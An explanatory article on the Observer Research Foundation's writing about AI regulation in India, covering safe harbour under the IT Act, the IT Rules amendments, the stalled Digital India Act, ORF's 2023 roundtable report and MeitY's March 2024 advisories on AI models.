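# The Observer Research Foundation on AI Regulation in India: the MeitY Advisories and the Digital India Act

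## ORF and the Indian law that applied to AI before 2023

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi whose authors write about foreign policy, economics and technology, and in recent years about how India should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). For most of that time, India had no statute on AI. It had the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which covers electronic records and online services, and a set of rules under that Act that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) could rewrite without a new law. Much of the Indian debate about AI has been about how far this older Act and its rules apply. ORF authors had joined the debate over their reach by 2022, when it was still about social media.

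### The think tank and its funders

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) dates its start to 1990, when India was beginning to open its economy. According to its official history, *The Beginning*, ORF was formed to give economists and policymakers an independent forum for an agenda of economic reform, and it still calls its work non-partisan. In *Parent Entity* (2020), the Indian magazine The Caravan reported that ORF took shape under the oversight of Dhirubhai Ambani, founder of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, and that Reliance has been by far its largest donor.

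The Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received*, which covers April 2016 to March 2025, lists Reliance as a source of core funding in every quarter but one. Core funding pays for the organisation rather than a named project, and only two donors outside the Reliance group gave any in those nine years. Together with the foreign donations listed in the Observer Research Foundation's *Foreign contributions received*, ORF's funding came to about 554 million rupees in the year to March 2025, of which Reliance supplied 225 million, or roughly two-fifths. The group owns Jio, one of India's largest telecom operators, so it has a direct stake in the legal requirements for online services.

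American technology companies contribute less to the budget. Facebook's Indian company, Google and Microsoft together gave about 16.7 million rupees in the same year, some 3 per cent of the total, but they are persistent donors. Facebook and Google were already on the list in the 2016–17 financial year, Microsoft made a single payment of 16.6 million rupees in December 2023, and Google gave again in May 2025. The Ministry of External Affairs is a frequent domestic donor, though MeitY is not on the list. The Ministry of External Affairs also runs the Raisina Dialogue, an annual geopolitical conference, jointly with ORF.

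ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology does most of its technology work. The centre's director, Sameer Suryakant Patil, works on cybersecurity and national security and once served in the secretariat of India's National Security Council, according to the World Economic Forum page *Sameer Suryakant Patil*. ORF's president, Samir Saran, founded CyFy, a yearly conference on cybersecurity and internet governance. The World Economic Forum page *Samir Saran* also lists him as a board member of Microsoft's Digital Peace Now. The Hewlett Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* records a $150,000 grant in 2020 for a "Cyber Initiative", and the MacArthur Foundation's page of the same title records a $50,000 grant in 2026 for a policy brief on AI and inclusion. ORF's *Cybersecurity and Internet Governance* page includes titles on auditing AI systems and on AI in weapons.

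The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) website groups its publications into short commentaries, including a series called Expert Speak, issue briefs, special reports, longer occasional papers and event reports. Nearly all of these publications name their authors, and a commentary by one fellow does not commit ORF to its view. Formal submissions to government are closer to an institutional view.

### How safe harbour works

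The IT Act defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or who provides a service with respect to that record. Ajaykumar, Chandola and Sarma noted in *Draft Amendments to the IT (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2022), an ORF special report, that the category includes telecom operators, internet providers, web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces. The definition applies to each record separately, so a newspaper is an intermediary for the comments that readers leave under an article and the publisher of the article itself.

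Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour from liability for third-party information that they make available or host. To qualify, an intermediary must either limit its function to providing access to a system that carries other people's information, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing the receiver, and selecting or modifying the content. In both cases, it must also observe "due diligence" as the government prescribes. It loses the protection if it helps to commit the unlawful act, or if it gains "actual knowledge" of unlawful material and fails to remove it quickly.

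Platforms once could not be sure what counted as "actual knowledge". If a complaint were enough, a cautious company would delete anything that drew one. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase. According to SCC Online, a legal publisher, the ruling requires a court order or a notification from the appropriate government authority. Ajaykumar and colleagues mention only the court order, which makes the ruling sound somewhat more protective than it was.

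MeitY controls the due diligence requirement, which is set out in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. In their original form, the rules required every intermediary to publish its terms and privacy policy, tell users what content they may not post, appoint a grievance officer, and take material down within 36 hours of a court order or government notice. Larger platforms, called "significant social media intermediaries", have additional duties. The Internet Society (2021) put the threshold at 5 million registered users in India and noted that this is not high for a country of India's size. These platforms must employ compliance staff resident in India and publish monthly reports. Messaging services above the threshold must also be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or the government orders it.

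A company that breaks the Rules loses the safe harbour in section 79. It can then be sued or prosecuted over what its users posted, under whatever ordinary law applies, though a court must still find it liable under that law. Jindal and Chopra, in *Precarious Provisions of Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*, a legal blog post, cite the police case that followed when Twitter allegedly hosted a user's image of a distorted map of India. For a platform with hundreds of millions of posts, the potential liability has no obvious limit, so in practice a new condition on safe harbour works much like a command.

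### Where a chatbot falls

A chatbot that composes its own answers fits this scheme badly because section 79 covers third-party information. A user's question is third-party information, and the company running the chatbot can plausibly claim to handle it as an intermediary. But the answer comes from the company's model rather than another user, and is produced on servers the company runs or rents, so it may not be third-party information. The company also does more than provide access to a system that carries other people's messages, and it can hardly deny selecting the content.

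The company can argue that the user's prompt determines the output, as a typist determines what a word processor prints. This is persuasive when a user asks for a specific defamatory sentence and gets it, but much less so when the model answers an innocent question about a named person with an invented crime. The company can also argue that the model only recombines text that third parties wrote, but section 79 covers information that others made available, and a new sentence containing a new falsehood does not obviously qualify.

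The duties in the IT Rules fit AI models no better than the protection does. The rules were written for posts that users upload and platforms remove after a complaint. Deleting an answer from one conversation does not stop the model from generating the same answer for someone else.

If the provider of a chatbot is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour and is responsible for the output as its own under the general law. But the IT Rules, which set duties for intermediaries, then do not bind it. A ministry that wants to govern chatbots through those Rules must first treat their providers as intermediaries, which gives those providers an argument for the immunity that the Act grants to carriers of other people's speech.

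The law is easier to apply to AI-made images and videos once somebody shares them. A faked video that a user uploads to a social network is third-party information, so the network has its usual duties. The 2021 Rules gave platforms 24 hours to act on a complaint about impersonation, including by "artificially morphed images". The law did not define synthetic media until the 2026 amendments.

### The 2022 amendments and ORF's objections

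On 6 June 2022 MeitY published draft amendments to the Rules. It proposed a Grievance Appellate Committee of government appointees to hear appeals from users unhappy with a platform's decision. The amendments would also have raised the standard of due diligence by requiring an intermediary to "ensure compliance" with its own terms and "cause" users not to post prohibited material.

ORF sent MeitY its comments in early July, and Ajaykumar and colleagues summarised them in the special report already mentioned. The report is the only ORF text on the IT Rules from 2021 to 2023 that is easy to find, though there may well be others. It is somewhat unclear whether it represents ORF's position, because the text presents the comments as ORF's but the web version ends with a notice that the views belong to the authors.

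Ajaykumar and colleagues objected mainly that requiring platforms to cause users not to post certain material would force them into proactive surveillance and editorial control. In their view, this duty contradicted both section 79, which protects a company because it merely carries other people's material, and *Shreya Singhal*, which had relieved platforms of judging legality for themselves. They asked MeitY to strengthen accountability while keeping "existing safe harbour provisions". They also opposed a 72-hour limit for dealing with removal requests, arguing that MeitY had given no reason for the figure and that haste would lead platforms to censor.

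They argued that Parliament should create the appeals committee by statute, because the forum was so important and MeitY's power to make rules under section 87 of the Act did not appear to extend that far. They thought the committee could not work without quasi-judicial powers, and they asked for it to include judicial members, independent members and technical experts. They also wanted safeguards against users taking the same complaint to both the committee and the courts in search of a better outcome. They accepted an appeals committee with real powers, but objected to the ministry setting one up on its own authority.

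Another clause would have required intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights. Ajaykumar and colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce it, because fundamental rights in Indian law can be enforced mainly against the state. That doubt looked weaker six months later, when a majority of the Supreme Court held in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (January 2023) that citizens can also enforce the rights to free speech and to life against private parties.

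Facebook's Indian company, which the amendments would affect, gave ORF 3.92 million rupees on 13 June 2022, a week after the draft appeared. ORF's donor list gives no purpose for the payment, and Facebook had been a donor for years, so the date alone does not prove a link to ORF's comments. The digital-rights group SFLC.in had also pressed MeitY for independent members on the committee, according to its page *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*.

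MeitY issued the final amendments on 28 October 2022 and made some concessions. The PRS Legislative Research summary *Amendments to IT Rules, 2021* records that intermediaries now had to make "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post prohibited material. This was a softer duty than the draft's. Two of the three members of each appellate committee had to be independent. The ministry kept the 72-hour limit for most kinds of complaint, as well as the clause on constitutional rights. It also did not change the legal authority it claimed. The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2022* rest on section 87(1) and on clauses (z) and (zg) of section 87(2), the provisions that Ajaykumar and colleagues had called insufficient.

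### Gaming and government fact-checking in 2023

The next amendments, of 6 April 2023, extended the same Rules to two more subjects. The first was online games played for money. IMPRI's *The IT Amendment Rules, 2023* describes a scheme in which games had to be verified and registered, and the services offering them had due diligence duties too. Parliament superseded this scheme in 2025 with an Act that bans online money games.

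The second was false information about the government. The amendment required intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to stop users from sharing anything about the central government's business that an official fact check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". The Hindu reported that the government meant to give the job to the fact-checkers of the Press Information Bureau, its publicity arm. A platform that left flagged material up would risk losing its safe harbour. The rule did not distinguish between false content made by people and by software, so it could have covered a false AI-made video of a minister.

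Kunal Kamra, a political satirist, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. According to *Decoding IT Amendment Rules*, a note by the law firm Fox Mandal, he argued that the rule violated the constitutional guarantees of equality, free speech and the freedom to carry on a trade, and that it went beyond what section 79 allows. The last argument closely resembles the ORF authors' complaint about the appeals committee, that a ministry had used rules to do what only Parliament could.

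Two High Court judges split on the case in January 2024. The government still moved to set up the unit, but the Supreme Court stayed it on 21 March 2024. In September 2024 a third High Court judge sided with Kamra, and the court struck down the fact-check rule.

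## The proposed Digital India Act and ORF's 2023 roundtable

While MeitY was amending the IT Rules, it was also planning to replace the IT Act, under which they were made. According to *Many mysteries of 'Digital India Bill'*, by the campaign group SaveOurPrivacy, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the ministry's junior minister, spoke of a "Digital India Act" at an event in April 2022, and the name stuck. He presented the proposal in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023.

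### What MeitY presented

In its slides for the meeting, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), MeitY argued that the IT Act was made for an internet with 5.5 million Indian users, and that 850 million Indians were now online. The ministry wanted a law that would keep the internet open and safe, protect users' rights, help start-ups and support the government's target of a trillion-dollar digital economy by 2025–26. To make the law easy to change, the Act would set out principles and leave the detail to rules that the government could update. Sourabh Lele reported in *Digital India Act to be more principle-based* that Chandrasekhar had already promised in January that the Act would be less prescriptive than its predecessor. Such a law would probably have left more for the ministry to decide than the IT Act does. Critics had complained that MeitY's rules exceeded its powers, and a law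 that widened those powers could have met that complaint.

MeitY also proposed separate rules for each class of intermediary: online marketplaces, digital media, search engines, gaming, streaming services, telecom providers, advertising technology, the largest social media platforms and AI. Listing AI as a class would have settled whether a chatbot provider is an intermediary, which the IT Act leaves unclear. The rules could then have given AI companies their own duties instead of ones borrowed from social media.

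On the same slide, MeitY asked whether intermediaries should have a safe harbour "at all". According to Index on Censorship's *Looking forward* (2024), Chandrasekhar said in Bengaluru that safe harbour assumed platforms had no control over what their users posted, and he doubted this was still true. MeitY returned to the question at a second dialogue, in Mumbai on 23 May. *Safe Harbour Protection* (2023), Sachin Dhawan's defence of the protection, summarised the government's argument at the two meetings as a claim that platforms had stopped being "dumb pipes" and now curated what people saw.

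That is a reasonable argument for holding a platform responsible for what it recommends, but a weaker one for making a web host or telecom operator liable for everything it carries, and the ministry's list of intermediaries included telecom operators. Index on Censorship warned that without safe harbour, platforms would have to police posts in advance to avoid liability, leaving censorship almost entirely to private companies. The ministry seemed to want platforms to remove more content but use less discretion. It noted that WhatsApp had banned 9.72 million Indian accounts in a single quarter of 2022 and called the platforms' efforts insufficient, yet it also wanted to regulate their "discretionary moderation" of fake news in the name of free speech.

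On a slide about online safety, MeitY proposed to define "hi-risk AI systems" and regulate them through a legal framework for testing their quality. The tests would cover algorithmic accountability, security flaws and the use of AI to target advertisements and moderate content. On other slides, the ministry proposed algorithmic transparency, periodic risk assessments by digital companies and a right against automated decisions. It did not specify which systems were high-risk, who would test them, or whether a failed test would keep a product off the market. It was more specific about spy-camera glasses, which it wanted to regulate strictly before they went on sale.

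Then, in April 2023, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister above Chandrasekhar, told Parliament that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, contrasts this statement with the slides as an example of how the government had gone back and forth. Vaishnaw reversed his position three years later, and *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026) pointed out that the 2023 reply had been his.

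Compulsory testing of high-risk systems is regulation of AI on any ordinary reading. The two positions are just about compatible if "a law" means a separate statute on AI, because the Digital India Act was to be a general internet law with some AI provisions. But Mohanty and Sahu attributed the mixed signals to real differences within the government, which seems more likely than a careful distinction between kinds of statute.

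### The unpublished bill

MeitY has never published a bill. The magazine Frontline noted in March 2023 that expected release dates of May and December 2022 had already passed. On 24 March, in a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital India Bill* (2023), Chandrasekhar confirmed that no draft had been published and described at length the procedure that one would follow. At the Mumbai dialogue the expected date was early June, according to LatestLaws, a legal news site, but in July there was still no draft.

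In December 2023 Chandrasekhar said that the draft was ready but that Parliament would not pass it before the 2024 general election, because the prime minister insisted on extensive consultation for every digital law. Rediff's *Digital India Act Delay* (2023) reported his remarks, including a warning against "overtly" demonising AI by looking only at safety and trust. If the draft was ready, the government could have published it for comment then and legislated later, but it chose not to.

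Critics therefore could judge the Act only from slides and speeches. The day after the Bengaluru meeting, Apar Gupta, executive director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in NDTV's *Need More Deliberations On Digital India Act Objectives* (2023) that the Act was meant to do too many things at once. His organisation later used press coverage alone to list everything the bill might regulate, from addictive apps to religious incitement. Chandrasekhar had encouraged broad readings by saying in Bengaluru that the Act would make illegal what was "currently legal but harmful".

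The proposal stalled after the election. Mohanty and Sahu reported that by November 2024 MeitY was considering amending the IT Act as a quicker alternative. Suvarna Mandal and Rishikaa's India chapter in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) could still describe only the 2023 presentation. In December 2025, Singh's *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (2025) relayed a report that the government would rely on existing laws for AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists the Act as in draft since 2023.

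Ministers and officials have since moved towards an AI-specific law, which may take over part of what the Digital India Act was meant to do. In mid-2026, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter from an association of privacy professionals, suggested the government might fold AI legislation into its long-running overhaul of the IT Act. The AI work is also late. MeitY had promised a consultation paper on AI regulation by early November 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

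### What ORF authors wrote about the proposal

ORF authors discussed the Digital India Act mainly as a companion to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023. Trisha Ray, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, reviewed the data law in ORF's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act lays an incomplete foundation* on 23 August. She welcomed its exemptions for start-ups but criticised its sweeping exemptions for government and its failure to compensate victims of data breaches. She expected the Digital India Act to cover online safety, cybersecurity, surveillance and AI, including algorithmic transparency, and thought a draft would probably appear within weeks. She described what the government had promised but did not say whether she thought India needed binding rules for AI.

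Amoha Basrur, Shravishtha Ajaykumar and Vaishnavi Sharma went a little further in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, a brief that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) published on 30 October. It came out of a roundtable that ORF held on 27 September with The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank. Speakers included people from Amazon Web Services, the payments company Razorpay, the national identity authority and the Internet Freedom Foundation.

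Basrur and colleagues recommended that the new regime address emerging technologies such as AI "explicitly", because the data law regulated them only indirectly. They said the aim was to use AI to improve data protection, so this was not a call for strict controls. They were firmer about governments, which they wanted the law to hold accountable as significant data fiduciaries, the data law's category for organisations that have extra duties because of how they use personal data. Neither they nor Ray addressed the ministry's question about safe harbour, although ORF's comments on the 2022 amendments had defended safe harbour.

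### The November roundtable

ORF addressed AI directly on 23 November 2023, in the first of a planned quarterly series of discussions called the Tech Huddle. Pranjal Sharma, an economic analyst and author, wrote the report, *AI Governance in India*, with Anirban Sarma, Amoha Basrur and Prateek Tripathi of ORF. The report describes its recommendations as "based on the roundtable discussion" but rarely indicates who held which view. Because a sentence in it may record a consensus, one participant's suggestion or the authors' own opinion, it would be a mistake to treat any single recommendation as ORF's position.

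Twenty-five people attended. Three of the six lead speakers had co-written the report, and the other three came from Microsoft, The Dialogue and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association. The discussants included people from NASSCOM, which represents Indian software companies, the software group iSPIRT, Coca-Cola, the law firm Ikigai Law and several consultancies. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi sent three people, and a journalist from The Hindu also took part. The attendance list includes no Indian officials or regulators and nobody from the Internet Freedom Foundation, which had supplied a speaker in September.

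Microsoft published a blueprint for AI governance in India in August 2023, which Sharma and colleagues cite, and has called for new laws on the most capable AI models. It paid ORF in December 2023, the month after the event, though the timing is not evidence of a link.

The report identifies risks at three layers of the AI "stack", the technologies that together make up a working system. The bottom layer is hardware, where the physical infrastructure can have weaknesses. The middle layer is foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The risks there are unsuitable training data, data collected without consent, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in the training data. The top layer is applications, which can leak confidential information or give malicious people new capabilities.

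Dividing the problem this way lets regulators address one layer and leave another alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest, for example, that data infrastructure could stay relatively open while the law regulated large language models, and that applications could face rules according to their risk. They leave the choice between regulating by sector and by risk for later. They also want guardrails for developers, deployers and users, which would spread responsibility widely but not settle who is liable when something goes wrong.

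The report is more specific about transparency. It proposes that developers and deployers disclose what an algorithm is for, what data it was trained on, and its likely biases and risks, and that generative models come with a means of detecting their output. Because detection tools may fail to identify where content came from, Sharma and colleagues also want watermarking, which embeds a signal in the content when the model produces it, to become standard. They would hold "dual-use" foundation models, meaning very capable ones with many possible applications, to higher standards. But they propose disclosure "guidelines", with no penalty for a company that discloses nothing.

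Sharma and colleagues argue for using existing law, starting from specific harms. They say statutes already cover some misuse of deepfakes and stolen data, so India can fill the gaps and adopt "precision regulation", with lighter penalties for minor lapses than for serious ones. The report points to the data protection Act, the IT Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. The Code is an odd choice because it governs how police and courts handle a case and does not define the main offences. Relying on the IT Act was also awkward in November 2023, when MeitY was planning to repeal it, and the report does not discuss the Digital India Act.

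Many in the industry favoured relying on existing law, and none of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed for their 2024 paper supported a standalone AI law. Sharma and colleagues add that India should take its time. They compare AI with mobile telephony, where operators, policymakers and regulators resolved their conflicts only once the technology had matured. But they also argue that AI is less predictable than electricity or nuclear energy, and unpredictability is usually a reason to impose controls early.

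### Licensing and the need for a new law

Sharma and colleagues call in the report for a "nodal" (lead) agency to license providers of AI technology and services, which is far from light-touch regulation. They add that all AI developers should use licensed providers, and they expect certificates and accreditation to build trust and give some assurance of safety. Their next recommendation is that new laws may not be necessary.

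These positions are partly compatible. The sentence about new laws concerns particular harms such as deepfakes, which a court can punish afterwards under a general statute, while a licence controls who may enter the market. But elsewhere the report makes the broader claim that AI regulation as such does not require new laws, so it matters whether anyone could run the licensing scheme without a new law.

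A voluntary scheme would not need a statute. Sharma and colleagues seem to have in mind MeitY's empanelment of cloud companies, in which the ministry checks providers against a basic standard and lists those that meet it. Empanelment matters mainly to companies that want government customers, since unlisted providers can still sell to private ones. The government could list AI providers in the same way and reserve its own contracts and subsidies for them. That might influence much of the market, but it would not require "all AI developers" to use licensed services.

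The IT Rules would not cover everyone either, since many AI developers are not intermediaries. Even the rules on AI-generated content that took effect in February 2026 apply only to intermediaries, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. MeitY could try to make the use of licensed AI a condition of safe harbour, but a developer with no safe harbour would lose nothing by ignoring it. In 2022, ORF's commentators also doubted that the ministry's rule-making power extended to creating an appeals committee, and that objection would apply more strongly to a licensing agency for a whole industry.

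The IT Act contains one licensing system, for companies that issue digital signature certificates, and specifies who grants a licence and on what grounds that official may suspend it. Licensing AI providers would need a similar statutory basis, because Indian citizens have a constitutional right to carry on a trade, which the state can restrict only by law. Regulators with statutory powers of their own, such as the Reserve Bank of India, could probably require the firms they supervise to use approved AI suppliers. But a compulsory scheme covering every developer would require Parliament to pass an Act or amend one. An amendment would still be new law, though it might count as "plugging gaps" in the report's terms.

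The licensing proposal is also hard to reconcile with the report's concern for small developers. Sharma and colleagues do not want regulation to disrupt developers who lack financial backing, and argue that it should focus on conglomerates large enough to cause widespread harm. They also warn that costly safeguards can price smaller players out of the market. A licence imposes fixed burdens, such as legal fees, audits and waiting time, which a large company can spread over many more customers.

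How licensing would affect start-ups depends on who counts as a provider. If only the companies that sell computing power and foundation models need a licence, a start-up that builds on their products does not. It might benefit, since it would not have to vet its suppliers itself, but it would have fewer to choose from, and those that remained would tend to be large. According to the report, Indian start-ups prefer using existing models to building their own, so any rise in price would affect them. If "service providers" includes anyone who offers an AI product to the public, the start-up needs a licence too.

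Openly released models are even harder to fit into a licensing scheme. A small team can download one and run it on its own machines, with no provider in the usual sense. A rule requiring all developers to use licensed providers would either fail to cover that team or forbid what it does.

An exemption below a certain size, or a licence only for the most capable models, would remove much of the conflict. The report's higher standards for dual-use models and its focus on large companies could support such a design, but Sharma and colleagues do not connect them to the licensing agency. Their proposal also differs from the permission requirement that MeitY briefly imposed in March 2024, which applied to deploying particular models. A licensed provider under the roundtable's scheme could presumably release a new model without seeking permission again, though the report leaves that open too.

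## The March 2024 advisories on AI models

MeitY's advisories on AI began with deepfakes. In November 2023, the government told social media platforms to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a report, according to the ORF paper *Elections, Accountability, and Democracy in the Time of A.I* (Batra, 2024). MeitY then sent an advisory to all intermediaries, which its written reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, dates to 26 December. The advisory directed companies to align their terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which lists the content that users may not post.

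Neither letter added much, since the IT Rules already imposed similar duties. A ministry needs no special power to remind companies of rules that already bind them. The advisory of 1 March 2024 went beyond such reminders.

### Gemini and the first March advisory

In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to datenschutz notizen's *A tale of two advisories*, Gemini answered that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MeitY's junior minister, accused Google of violating India's IT laws and wrote on X that unreliability did not exempt a platform from the law.

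It is unclear which rule, if any, Google had broken. "The IT Rules don't say anything about bias," Prateek Waghre, then executive director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, told the news site Scroll for its article *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*. The accusation also depended on Google being responsible for Gemini's output under rules written for companies that carry other people's content.

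On 1 March, MeitY told intermediaries and platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. Batra writes that the government, anxious about the coming general election, was reacting to the Gemini post. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory came from another agency's influence rather than from MeitY itself. Both accounts may be true, though by then MeitY's officials had good reason to disown the advisory.

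The Wire collected many angry replies, including one from Bindu Reddy, who runs the American company Abacus.AI, saying that India had "just kissed its future goodbye". On 4 March Chandrasekhar responded on X that the advisory applied to large platforms and not to start-ups. He also called the permission process an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, asked how the government could insure anyone against a private lawsuit. Only a change in the law, not a letter from the government, would stop a consumer from suing over a model the ministry had approved.

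The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, objected to the start-up exemption on the grounds that any AI firm could count as a start-up in such a new field, and that large platforms could move their AI work into separate companies. Communications Today reported the objection in *Govt's AI advisory sparks expert discontent, urges clarity*. The exemption also appeared only in a post on a minister's personal account, but the advisory itself still addressed every intermediary and platform.

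MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. Companies had been due to report on their compliance the next day, according to the compliance firm Lexplosion.

### The two texts compared

| Clause | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed before offering an under-tested or unreliable model to users in India | Dropped |
| Warning about unreliable output | Required | Kept |
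| Consent pop-up | Suggested as the way to warn users | Kept, with "equivalent" mechanisms also allowed |
| Metadata on synthetic content | Should identify the tool used and the content's first originator | Kept, and extended to anyone who later alters the content |
| Bias and elections | Models must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Kept |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | Dropped, but companies must comply at once |

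The revision removed the two clauses that would have put companies in direct contact with the ministry but kept almost everything else. The new text was broader in some respects. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a law firm's note, points out that the due diligence duties now covered all intermediaries and platforms, whereas Chandrasekhar had limited the earlier advisory to large ones. The revision therefore brought start-ups that his post had exempted back within the advisory's scope eleven days later, though with lighter duties.

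The metadata clause attracted less attention than the permission clause but would burden companies considerably. The tracing duty in the IT Rules applies only to large messaging services, and only when officials order it. MeitY now wanted intermediaries of every size to build identification into synthetic content in advance, as the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan noted. The clause covered anything that might be used as misinformation or a deepfake. Since a company can't know which of its outputs somebody will misuse, the safe course would be to tag all of them. Even that works poorly for text, because the metadata is lost when a user copies a chatbot's answer into a message.

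JSA also found the pop-up clause muddled. A consent pop-up is meant to get a user's agreement, but MeitY wanted it to deliver a warning. MeitY did not explain in either text what would happen if the user declined.

### Legal force

The IT Act lets the government "prescribe" conditions for safe harbour, but it defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules, which the government must publish in the official gazette and lay before Parliament. An advisory goes through neither step. MeitY could use an advisory to remind intermediaries of Rule 3(1)(b), but neither the Act nor the Rules required permission for AI models, so the advisory would have had to create that requirement.

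In *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a note on the 1 March text, the firm JSA identified one provision in the IT Rules for issuing advisories. That provision concerns publishers, and JSA doubted that it extended to AI governance. JSA added that Indian courts had repeatedly held advisories to be non-binding. It also reported that Chandrasekhar and the cabinet minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had both said compliance was voluntary.

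That is hard to reconcile with MeitY's advisories. In the 1 March advisory, MeitY set a deadline, demanded a report and warned of penal consequences, and it repeated the warning in the replacement. The warning was accurate only in the narrow sense that an intermediary can lose its safe harbour by breaching the IT Rules. Ignoring an advisory is not in itself an offence.

A non-binding advisory can still put pressure on a company. Someone suing a platform over a deepfake could cite the advisory as evidence of what due diligence required, and the platform would have to persuade the court otherwise. Large companies also need MeitY's goodwill on many other matters, so they might well have applied for permission even if their lawyers advised that they had no duty to.

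MeitY addressed the letters to "intermediaries" and "platforms". The IT Act defines "intermediary", but Khaitan & Co pointed out in *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* that neither the Act nor the IT Rules define "platform". Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan could not see how a platform that is not an intermediary could be liable for breaking the Rules. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's categories were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. If the company behind a chatbot is not an intermediary, the advisory bound it no more than the Rules did.

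It is unclear how much testing a model needs to avoid being "under-tested", because MeitY named no test, pass mark or body to judge the results. "Unreliable" is even harder to define, since every large language model makes mistakes, and the same model may be dependable at summarising a document but poor at recalling case law. An update can also change a model's behaviour after approval. The clause, as quoted from the 1 March text in Sinha (2024), *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, also covered "software(s) or algorithm(s)", so read literally it applied to much more than chatbots.

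MeitY kept both terms on 15 March without defining them, but the vagueness now had much milder consequences for companies. A firm unsure whether its model was unreliable could add the warning, whereas under the earlier text the same uncertainty could have kept the product off the market.

### A small firm's chatbot

Suppose ten people in Pune sell a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rental law. They pay a large American company for access to the model behind it rather than training their own.

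On 2 March 2024, the firm would have had to decide whether the advisory covered it. If it assumed so, it would have had to judge whether the model was under-tested, though only the American company knew how it had tested the model. The firm would probably have concluded that a chatbot giving legal information is sometimes unreliable and that the firm needed permission, but MeitY had published no application form, criteria or timetable. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* mentions a proposal that developers might have to give a demonstration or submit to a stress test. The firm would also have had to warn users, attach identifying metadata to answers that might mislead, guard against bias and send MeitY a status report within two weeks.

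Under Chandrasekhar's post of 4 March, the Pune firm would not have needed permission, if it was willing to rely on a post that contradicted the ministry's letter. But the American supplier was clearly not a start-up. If the supplier had to wait for permission to offer its model in India, the Pune firm would have had to wait too, or find another model.

From 15 March the firm could launch without asking permission. It still had to warn users, through a pop-up or similar notice, that answers might be wrong, and explain in its terms what would happen to users who dealt in unlawful content. The duties on metadata, bias and elections also remained. The firm would depend on its supplier for most of this, since it could write a warning itself but could do little about bias in a model it did not control.

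The licensing scheme in the Observer Research Foundation's 2023 roundtable report would have put the main burden on the supplier. The Pune firm would have had to choose a licensed supplier, and might have needed its own licence if the scheme treated it as a service provider. If licences covered providers rather than individual models, the scheme would have been more predictable for such a small firm than the 1 March advisory, but considerably more demanding than the 15 March one.

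### Nimble policy or an unlawful order

In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a 7 May 2024 brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, Karthik Nachiappan read the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. In this account, MeitY saw the objections, changed course within two weeks and left companies to balance innovation and risk themselves, while making clear that "the hammer will be nearby". Nachiappan expected the change to encourage large American companies to bring new models to India.

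This argument has some merit, since two weeks is very fast for a ministry to abandon a policy, and a formal rule would have taken longer to undo. But in the brief Nachiappan also makes much of the case against the advisory, complaining that MeitY had not identified its targets, defined its terms or tied the measure to an existing law, and that the ministers' clarifications "muddied the waters further".

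Apar Gupta, Waghre's predecessor at the Internet Freedom Foundation, argued that the advisory was unlawful. If he is right, the ministry should not have issued the order, however quickly it made the correction. The legal analysis supports Gupta on the permission clause, which had no visible basis in the Act or the Rules. The ministers mainly defended the advisory as voluntary, which amounts to conceding that they could not have enforced it.

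MeitY could also move so quickly because it had skipped the steps of making a rule. Consultation would have slowed the advisory down but would probably have exposed the problem with start-ups before companies had to react. The 15 March text did not settle the question of authority either. MeitY dropped the demand most open to challenge but kept setting duties for AI companies by letter, and the replacement was still in force in November 2024, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

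### Government, industry and civil society

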